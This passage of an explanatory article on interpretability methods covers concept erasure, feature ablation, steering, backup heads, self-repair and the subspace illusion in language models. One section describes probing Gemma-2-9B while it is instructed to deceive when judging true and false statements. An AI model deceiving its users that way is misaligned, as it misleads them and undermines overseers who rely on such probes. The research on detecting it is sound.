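where *I* is the matrix that leaves *x* unchanged. Each round also removes whatever else the model stored along that direction. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token, so 100 rounds would remove 13 per cent of its dimensions. This is why the comparison with random directions matters so much.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. It relies on the fact that a linear probe can't achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For a yes-or-no property, let μ be the overall average, δ the difference between the average for yes and the average for no, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how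 the numbers vary together. Then

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no, the two answers are equally common, and the two numbers vary independently. The overall average is then (2, 1), and LEACE changes an activation of (3.5, 0) to (2, 0). Projecting out the first number would give (0, 0), which is further from the activations the model normally produces. For a property with k possible values, such as a statement's height in a reasoning tree, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

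Both methods remove only information that a linear probe can decode, so the same information can remain in nonlinear form. They don't work with Hou and colleagues' probe, which compares attention profiles and so has no direction to project out. They would suit Zhong and colleagues' linear probes, which decode a statement's depth from the activations.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which they used repeated projection to erase grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how well it could still predict missing words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not reliably show how much the property matters to the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Tiwari and colleagues also cite Canby and colleagues, who later argued that such an intervention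 must be complete, removing all of the targeted property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone.

### Features that the probe reads and features that the model uses

A probe's direction combines many smaller pieces of information, and the model may use only some of them. To separate the pieces, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. Feature *i* has a direction *dᵢ* and a strength *fᵢ*, so subtracting *fᵢdᵢ* from the activation removes the feature.

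Gemma-2-9B was told to deceive while judging factual statements as true or false. The probe was a direction that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they align with this direction and, separately, by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in a feature's strength would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is more than chance but a small minority.

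The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The learned set contained the features that contribute most to the probe's reading, adjusted for their usual strength. The shared features ranked high on both lists.

| Features removed | Answers flipped, % | Change in the probe's reading, % |
|---|---|---|
| Learned set | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 4.9 |
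| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction affected the probe more than three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. Projecting out the whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but the features most closely aligned with it account for only part of that effect.

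The random control is weaker than it looks because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random will often remove nothing. The comparison with the probe's closest features is fairer, because removing those changed the activations more than removing the shared features did. The gap narrowed on statements that were not used to choose the features, where removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and removing 28 features from the probe's list alone flipped 8.5 per cent.

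Some flipped answers change from wrong to correct, so the number of flips can overstate the number of correct answers lost. In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers and lowered accuracy from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent. These figures imply that about 74 correct answers became wrong and 16 wrong answers became correct. The features were therefore necessary, under this ablation, for about 23 per cent of the original correct answers. But 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so removing the features may have biased the model towards "False" without making it worse at telling true statements from false ones.

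Removing more features doesn't always have a larger effect. The flip rate rose to 31 per cent with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10 per cent with 126. Tiwari and colleagues found that the last features pushed the answers the opposite way. An experimenter who tried only the largest set would have greatly underestimated how much the features matter.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used stricter controls. They studied five models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, and the researchers identified the features active in both runs. Removing these features from the direct run substantially lowered the probability of the model's answer. As controls, the researchers removed the same number of features that were active in only one of the runs,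 and one version also matched the size of the change to the activation. The controls had almost no effect, so neither the number of features removed nor the size of the change explains the result.

The amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the effect of removing the shared features. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54 per cent also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. The effect also depended on the layer and was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, so a removal test at a single layer can miss it. Removal can also lower an answer's probability, for example from 0.95 to 0.6, without changing which answer the model gives.

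### Search patterns in latent reasoning models

In latent reasoning models, researchers can detect a structure that accuracy doesn't depend on. An ordinary language model turns its final activation into a word before it continues, while a latent reasoning model feeds that activation, called a latent thought, back in as its next input. Hao and colleagues' model, Coconut, learns to do this in stages. It first writes out its steps in words, and latent thoughts gradually replace them.

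Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on graph problems, where the model follows a chain of links from a starting point to a target. When they read out the latent thoughts, they found a pattern resembling breadth-first search, a method that examines everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on. Early thoughts spread probability over several candidates, and later ones concentrated it on those that led to the target.

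*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compares Coconut with models that lack parts of its design. The team trained versions of GPT-2 for graph problems and for arithmetic. One version has the same training stages as Coconut but uses fixed, learned pause tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it feeds nothing back into the model. Another is a Coconut variant whose training draws on other stages 30 per cent of the time. The team also trained CODI, a latent reasoning model that learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts.

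The pause-token model doesn't feed thoughts back, yet it showed the same search pattern as Coconut, so the pattern doesn't come from that feedback. The mixed-stage variant does feed thoughts back but showed the reverse pattern, with high probability on candidates near the start and less on deeper ones.

The results on arithmetic were similar. The pause-token model's positions matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did, although earlier researchers had decoded such results from CODI's latent thoughts and inferred that it uses those thoughts as a scratchpad. In every model, the match between each thought and the corresponding solution step also declined sharply with depth.

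The team then removed either all the latent thoughts or all the pause tokens and measured accuracy. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a more recent model from Meta. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Graphs, GPT-2 | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic, Llama | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
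| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

On graphs, GPT-2 Coconut's latent thoughts show a clear search pattern, but the model is almost exactly as accurate without them. It got 2 per cent of the questions wrong with the thoughts in place, so removing them turned at most 2.2 per cent of the answers from right to wrong, even if it also corrected every original error. The probability of necessity (PN) for the thoughts is therefore between 0.002 and 0.02. All four Llama models scored above 99 per cent on graphs, and removing the thoughts did not change their scores.

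On arithmetic, at least 28.0 of Coconut's 35.7 points of accuracy depended on the thoughts, so PN is at least 0.78. This is evidence about the thoughts as a whole, not about any pattern in them, because removing a thought removes everything at that position, including any computation that the probe doesn't detect. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the pattern, though unchanged accuracy would show that no pattern at those positions was necessary.

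The mixed-stage variant's accuracy rose from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent when its thoughts were removed. I suspect it went back to writing its steps in words, because some of its other training stages included written steps and its new score is close to the 41.9 per cent of a GPT-2 trained to write out all its reasoning. If so, the test compared hidden steps with written ones and doesn't show that the model can do without steps. The improvement also doesn't show that the thoughts were useless for every question, since accuracy could have fallen on some questions while the average rose. In the Llama version, the score fell slightly, by about its margin of error.

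The team also tested restoration with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They copied activations from a run on one question into a second run, on a question with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved back towards the first answer by

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. KL_corrupted compares the second run with the first before any copying, and KL_patched compares them afterwards. If copying reduces the divergence from 2.0 to 0.5, IE is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

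On graphs, copying the thoughts into the second run restored nothing, while copying the activations at the question's tokens restored most of the first run's output. On arithmetic with GPT-2, copying all the thoughts together gave the best recovery for Coconut, the mixed-stage variant and CODI. But in the Llama version of Coconut, restoring the thoughts in another run had a negligible effect, even though removing them cut arithmetic accuracy by almost two thirds. The thoughts seem necessary for most of this model's correct answers but not sufficient to produce them.

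In a third experiment, the team looked for the directions within each thought to which the model's error is most sensitive. On arithmetic, projecting out these directions lowered accuracy in every model, while projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect. On graphs, projecting out the sensitive directions didn't lower accuracy. But when the team multiplied the activation along them by a large factor, Coconut and the pause-token model changed their answers on graphs more often than when the team amplified random directions. These directions can therefore influence answers even when the model doesn't need them to be accurate, so the team treats the use of latent thoughts as a matter of degree.

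Each trained model handled only one task, so the contrast between graphs and arithmetic may partly reflect differences between the models. The models were also small and had only six latent thoughts. Neither limitation affects the finding for Coconut on graphs, which concerns one trained model on one kind of question.

### Adding along the probe's direction

Steering experiments are easy to mistake for removal tests, because both start from a direction that a probe has found. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of Pythia language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested eight copies of each, saved at different points in training, on four kinds of task. Linear probes could read the relevant variable almost perfectly from the earliest copy onwards, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 at all sizes. The models' own answers took much longer to reflect it. For the largest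 model, the AUROC of its answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the designated answer. For comparison, Xun added random directions of the same length at the same place. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training point, the effect of the probe's direction was within two standard deviations of the effects of the random directions. In four combinations from early in training, the probe's direction made the designated answer less likely, and in one combination it made that answer more likely. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about two of the 48 would fall outside this range by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence of an effect.

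A direction that can be used to read a variable is therefore often ineffective for steering the model, at least when the experimenter adds it at a single layer. Xun describes the null results as a test of the assumption that the same direction works for both, and doesn't claim that steering is impossible. The results also don't show whether Pythia needs the variable, which would require erasing the direction and measuring accuracy.

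In the early results, the probe could already read the variable almost perfectly when the largest model's answers were close to chance. Having the information in a readable form was evidently not sufficient for the model to answer correctly.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, obtained a similar null result with Gemma 3 4B. People's willingness to take risks depends on whether earlier gains and losses are settled or still open. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in the model's activations that separates the two cases, then shifted the activations along it while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Shifting them towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength of the shift. Shifting them the other way also raised the average, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case.

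The activations at first seemed to predict the bets, which were 84 francs higher for each increase of one standard deviation along the direction. After Walsh and Barkett accounted for the subject of the question, the amounts involved and other features of the prompt, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. This result and the steering test both suggest that the direction has little influence on the bets, but neither directly measures what the model would do without it.

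### Necessity and sufficiency for individual answers

Huang and Wang tested both removal and restoration on the same questions. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, a country's flag and asked for the country's capital. They also asked the same question with a plain grey image instead, and kept only the cases the model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly without it. This excluded answers the model could guess from the question alone.

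They then found directions associated with the country, leaving out any that correspond to the name of the capital. If *P* projects onto these directions, the altered activation in the removal test is

h′ = (I − P)h_flag + P h_grey.

The activation keeps everything from the flag run except the part along the country directions, which comes from the grey run. If the answer becomes wrong, the country information was necessary for it. The restoration test swaps "flag" and "grey" in the formula, which puts the country information into the grey run. If the answer becomes correct, the information was sufficient in that run. The necessity rate and the sufficiency rate are the shares of questions that pass each test.

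With the largest set of directions, about 85 per cent of the answers passed the sufficiency test, but only 15 per cent passed both tests. So for about 70 per cent, the country information was sufficient but not necessary. The necessity rate must be between 15 and 30 per cent, because it includes the 15 per cent that passed both tests and at most another 15 per cent that failed the sufficiency test. With only 50 flags, 15 per cent is at most eight answers.

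The part of the activation outside the country directions still comes from the flag run and could contain enough information about the flag to identify the country or the capital. A backup mechanism could also have produced the answer. The necessity rate therefore applies only to these directions, and the model might fail much more often if the intervention removed all information about the country.

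Huang and Wang repeated the tests on nine models from three families. In every family, the necessity rate fell as the models got larger. One explanation is that larger models have more ways to reach the same answer. Another is that Huang and Wang used 25 directions per country for every model, which may capture a smaller share of what a larger model stores. The second explanation fits the Qwen models, where the sufficiency rate also fell with size, better than the Gemma and DeepSeek models, where it rose.

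### Replacing one intermediate step with another

An experimenter can also replace an intermediate step with a different one. When Huang and Wang replaced the information about Canada with information about Australia, the model answered Canberra instead of Ottawa, even though the image still showed the Canadian flag. Swaps using as few as five directions per country produced the new country's capital in nearly every case.

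This can be consistent with the low necessity rate, even though the model, the flags and the question were the same, because a swap both removes the old information and adds evidence for a different answer. Any remaining trace of Canada then has to outweigh strong evidence for Australia. When the replacement comes from a grey image, there is no such competing evidence, so the trace may be enough for the model to answer Ottawa. A successful swap is good evidence that the model can use the intermediate step, but it can make the answer seem much more dependent on that step than it is.

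The best-known example in a large commercial model is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model can determine the capital through an intermediate step, identifying the state, that it never writes out.

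The same tracing showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. In Mackie's terms, the Texas features belong to one set of conditions for the answer, and the direct path may belong to another. The California swap can't show whether the direct path would have been enough, because the swap promotes Sacramento. Testing this would require suppressing the Texas features without substituting another state's, and then suppressing the direct path, both alone and together with the Texas features.

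Gurnee and colleagues ran similar swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, which Huang and Wang adapted for images, finds directions in a model's activations that tend to make it produce particular words later. According to Huang and Wang, swapping the intermediate concept for another redirected answers to two-step questions. In separate experiments, swapping an entity changed the answers to questions about several of its attributes. Like the California swap, these results don't show how often the model would still answer correctly if the concept were removed rather than replaced.

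The result of a swap also depends on how much of the concept it covers. Huang and Wang used the Canadian flag to test Gurnee and colleagues' version, which exchanges a single direction for each of two words. The model then named the country as Australia but still gave Ottawa as the capital. When they swapped 25 directions per country, it gave Canberra. The narrower swap alone might have suggested that the model finds the capital without first identifying the country.

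It also matters where the swap is made. Huang and Wang describe work by Zahedi and colleagues on two-step questions that start from a city and ask for a capital. The intermediate state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the question, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. Huang and Wang also describe a study in which Kawada and Kellis examined whether models accept an answer that someone else supplies. They split each activation into a part that Gurnee and colleagues' method can put into words and a remainder, then swapped each part between runs that accepted the supplied answer and runs that did not. In Llama and Qwen models, swapping the remainder lowered the acceptance rate, but swapping the readable part did not change it.

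## How removal tests go wrong

Removal tests can miss a structure that the model needs if the structure's function or information survives elsewhere. They can also make an unneeded structure look necessary if the edit breaks something else.

| What goes wrong | False result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the model takes over | Needed looks unneeded | Remove the parts together |
| A copy of the information survives | Needed looks unneeded | Probe again with a nonlinear probe, and erase at later layers too |
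| The replacement values still carry the information | Needed looks unneeded | Take values from runs in which the information differs |
| The erasure takes correlated information with it | Unneeded looks needed | Break the correlation in the probe's training data, and test the edit on tasks that don't involve the structure |
| The edit creates activations that never normally occur | Usually unneeded looks needed | Use values from real runs, and vary the dose |
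| The edit works through a direction that is normally inactive | Unneeded looks needed | Test the parts of the direction separately |

### Backup mechanisms

GPT-2 provided the first clear case of a backup mechanism, a part of the model that takes over when another part is ablated. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 scored the correct name, here Mary, above the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference between their logits was 3.56.

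Three attention heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to the correct name from the last position and copy it to the output. Knocking out all three together reduced the difference in scores between the two names by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight backup heads with the most direct influence on the output, four closely resemble the name movers, while the others behave differently, for example by copying both names equally.

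This result shows that GPT-2 doesn't need those three heads, but it doesn't show that copying the name is unnecessary. The name appears early in the sentence and only attention can bring it to the last position, so some head has to copy it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then compared this with how far the score fell when they ablated the layer. The fall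 should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the preferred answer but lower it less after an ablation. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so the measured drop there would be less than a third of a layer's direct contribution. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation. They conclude that the model is more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components, which makes the size of the drop a poor guide to importance.

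Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original contribution and the correct token's score rose. An average rate of self-repair therefore says little about whether a particular answer depended on a particular head.

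### Repair without a backup

Some of this self-repair doesn't involve another component taking over. Before computing the scores, a model divides its final list of numbers by a factor proportional to the list's overall size. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the model makes the list smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. If *S* is the factor before the ablation and *S′* the factor after it, then

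Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S/S′* is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is only a rough indication. Rescaling enlarges all tokens' scores by almost the same factor, so it rarely changes which token scores highest. It can therefore distort a test that measures scores, but should have little effect on one that counts correct answers.

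A removal test can also understate a component's contribution when a later component partly cancels it. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has replaced the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons, the individual units of MLP blocks, often account for much of this effect. In LLaMA-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10 per cent of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases where that head mattered most.

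Cancellation also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that successive layers make in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' updates was about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite directions. When they altered a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The effect is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

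A small drop after an ablation can mean that a backup took over a function the model needs, or that later components would have cancelled most of the removed output anyway. An experimenter can tell these apart by checking whether later components add new support for the answer after the ablation or only subtract less from it.

### Two routes, each of them enough

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. It still answers 94 correctly if an experimenter removes either route A or route B alone, but only 20 if the experimenter removes both. A researcher who tested the routes one at a time would conclude that the model needs neither.

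Each single removal produced only six errors, so the model must have answered at least 88 questions correctly in both. It can have answered at most 20 of those correctly after the joint removal. For at least 68 questions, then, either route was enough, but the model failed when both were removed.

The probability of necessity (PN) can be bounded as before, by allowing for wrong answers that a removal might have corrected.

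| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The model needs route A | Only for 1 to 6 of the 95 correct answers (PN between 0.01 and 0.06) |
| The model needs route B | Likewise |
| The model needs at least one of the two | Yes, for 75 to 80 of the 95 (PN between 0.79 and 0.84) |
| The model needs route A once route B is gone | Yes, for 74 to 80 of the 94 answers that were still correct |
| The model needs the reasoning tree | Depends on what the routes compute |

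If both routes work through the tree, removing one leaves a complete copy of the structure in place, and the model may need the tree for most of its answers. If route A works through the tree and route B recalls memorised answers, the model can answer nearly every question without the tree. The four accuracies are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what route B does, for example by testing it on questions that the model can't have memorised. The remaining 20 per cent also needs to be compared with chance, because guessing among five answer options would produce the same accuracy.

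The accuracies also don't show whether route B was active all along or started working only when route A failed. This doesn't affect whether A was necessary, but it does affect what we should say caused the answer. If B was inactive in the original run, A produced the answer even though the model didn't need A. McGrath and colleagues raise this question about their own results and suggest that formal theories of what causes a particular event could help answer it.

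Removing heads together is the remedy, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Wang and colleagues' full account of the name task involves 26 heads, which gives about 67 million possible sets. They removed random sets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, and each time the heads in their account scored close to the complete model. But when they searched step by step for the sets that would produce the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original difference in scores, so their account had missed something that the model can use.

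It takes less computation to search again after every removal for components that have begun to support the answer, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. Larger removals also do more general damage, so each one needs to be compared with an equally large removal elsewhere.

### Information that survives the erasure

Erasure can leave information in a model even when a newly trained linear probe can't detect it. Suppose a model stores yes as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and no as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. The average is (0, 0) for both answers, so LEACE, the one-step erasure method, changes nothing, and a linear probe trained on these activations learns only to guess the same way every time. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and an MLP block can tell the answers apart by computing an equivalent of this product. If the model also stores the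 answer in linear form, LEACE will erase that copy and the linear probe will fail, but accuracy may not change. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the information.

Information can also return after the experimenter completely erases it at one layer and position. A later attention head may copy it from another position, or later layers may recompute it from the question. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the erasure at later layers and probe for the information there too.

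The replacement values can restore information as well. Wang and colleagues knocked out heads by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They chose these sentences because averaging over the original kind would have preserved anything those sentences have in common, such as one name appearing twice. A test of reasoning trees could preserve information in the same way if its replacement values came from questions whose trees have the same shape.

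Training a model to hide information is no more dependable. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained text classifiers to do their task while making a probe for another concept fail. The classifiers' reliance on the concept fell on one dataset but remained substantial, and it did not fall significantly on the other three. The probe's score couldn't show whether the concept was gone, because if the concept and the correct answer agree in 80 per cent of the examples, a probe can score 80 per cent from features of the answer alone, even after a perfect erasure.

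### Erasing the wrong features

That correlation also causes the opposite error. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for a perfect score. Training favours the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and correlated features can widen that gap. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes some of the information the model needs for its task.

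Suppose the first number in an activation carries the answer to the task and the second carries the concept. The model answers yes if the first number is positive and ignores the second. A correct probe for the concept would read only the second number, but because the concept and the answer are correlated, the trained probe reads along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The correct answer is yes for both, but the model now answers no to the first. The projection has lowered the model's accuracy even though the model never used the concept, and it has made the model's answers depend on the concept.

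To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They applied iterative nullspace projection, which removes the directions found by successive probes. A good method would have left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept and the answer were correlated in the probe's data. On two collections of tweets it fell below 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Under amnesic probing, each drop would have counted as evidence that the classifier used the concept.

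LEACE reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the task feature *m* and the concept *p* are each 1 or −1 and agree in 80 per cent of cases, which is a correlation of 0.6. LEACE's formula replaces *m* with *m* − 0.6*p*. This keeps the sign of *m*, so a model that uses only the sign still answers correctly. But when *m* and *p* agree, the magnitude shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and a little noise from elsewhere in the model could flip the answer. If *m* and *p* are uncorrelated in the data used to fit the erasure, LEACE leaves *m* unchanged.

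In ProofWriter questions at depth 1, a statement's place in the reasoning tree coincides with whether it is a fact or a rule. An erasure fitted to these questions would remove the difference between facts and rules along with the order of the steps, so accuracy could collapse even in a model that never used the order. The usual control, removing random directions, would not reveal this error because random directions are unlikely to encode the difference between facts and rules. A better check is to prompt the edited model to identify the rules. If it can't, the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed the tree.

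Liu and Chen (2026) used stricter controls of this kind in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They edited the internal state of a small model that predicts the motion of two colliding objects, to give an object a different velocity or position. They compared each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. The velocity edits passed, while the position edits failed the checks for specificity.

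Canby and colleagues require an intervention to be both complete and selective. An incomplete intervention can make a needed property look unneeded, and an unselective one can make an unneeded property look needed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores completeness and selectivity from 0 to 1 using probes and defines reliability as their harmonic mean. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores low on completeness, which the harmonic mean penalises heavily.

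Selectivity depends on how far the edit moves a probe's reading of some other property, compared with the furthest it could have moved. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

selectivity = 1 − d(after, before) / m,

where *d* is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probe's probabilities and *m* is the largest value *d* could take. If the probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, *d* is 0.2, *m* is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. With a completeness of 0.9, reliability would be 0.82.

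The same paper reports perfect completeness for its own method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. That score covers only what the checking probe can detect, so it would miss a copy of the property in another form. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more forceful methods may remove more of the property but also damage more of everything else, which makes it hard to tell whether the removal or the damage changed the model's behaviour.

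### Activations that never normally occur

Ablation can also put a model into states that no input would produce. Suppose an attention head always outputs a number between 9 and 11, a later component needs a number close to 10 to work correctly, and the variation within that range doesn't affect the answer. Setting the head's output to zero breaks the later component and makes the information in the head look necessary, even though replacing the output with 10 would leave the answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues avoided setting outputs to zero for this reason.

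Zeros can also make a helpful component look harmful. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could respond. On some tokens, setting the head's output to zero raised the score of the correct token, although the head had been supporting it. They also ablated another head on the tokens where it contributed most. The factor that normalises the final list shrank in every case with zeros, in 99 per cent of cases with averages and in 91 per cent with values from other texts. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the factor fixed during the ablation.

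Replacing activations with values from other real runs is safer but noisier. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation because the effect varied considerably between prompts. A replacement value may also never occur alongside the rest of the activations in a real run.

As a further check, the experimenter can remove a quarter of the structure, then half, then all of it, and record the model's scores for the answers as well as its accuracy. If the correct answer's score starts to fall after small removals, while the activations are still within their usual range, the model probably depends on the structure. A collapse that begins only outside that range suggests that the removal damaged the model. But it could also happen because a computation that uses the structure fails past some threshold, so the experimenter should repeat the test by removing the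 same amounts along random directions.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* shows why comparing against random directions matters when interventions are strong. Removing directions lowered accuracy on arithmetic only when they were the most sensitive ones. But amplifying directions by factors of up to 100 changed the answers about equally often whether the directions were random or sensitive.

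### The subspace illusion

Copying a direction's value from another run avoids some of these problems, but it has a hidden weakness, which Makelov and colleagues described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

A toy model has three internal numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs 2*b* + *c*. A positive output means yes and a negative one means no. The activations (*a*, *b*, *c*) are (1, 0, 1) for yes and (−1, 0, −1) for no. Both *a* and *c* encode the answer, but the output doesn't depend on *a*. Changing *b* would change the output, but *b* is always zero.

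Now suppose an experimenter tests the direction midway between *a* and *b*, which is (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. Copying the value along this direction from the no run into the yes run gives (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, exactly as in the no run. The experimenter would conclude that the direction carries the answer, although the model computes the answer entirely through *c*, which the patch didn't change. The output changed because the patch carried the difference in *a* over into *b*, which affects the output.

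A removal test on this model fails in the same way. Projecting out the direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and (−1, 0, −1) into (−0.5, 0.5, −1). The output is 0 in both cases, so accuracy falls to chance and the direction looks completely necessary, even though the model never used it. Testing the parts separately exposes the error, because removing *a* alone or *b* alone changes nothing.

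Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 when it chose between two names and when it recalled facts. The risk is greatest when a computer searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search will combine an unread number with an inactive one if that increases the effect.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can also cover explanations that everyone would consider correct, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They accepted that the examples had been useful. Their reply gives good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because it splits into parts that do nothing alone, since a model could spread one variable over several numbers. But the three-number model shows that a successful patch can't, by itself, identify the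 direction that normally carries the information. The two sides disagree about how often this error occurs in trained models.

### Several mechanisms for one set of results

A removal test that avoids all these errors can show that the model needs certain activations, but it may not show what they compute. For example, a network might report whether exactly one of two switches is on. One unit is active if at least one switch is on, a second is active if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. The network could be applying the rule "either, but not both", or it could be counting the switches that are on and checking whether the total is one. Removing either unit gives results that fit both descriptions.

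In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested how often a network's behaviour has more than one explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the same causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

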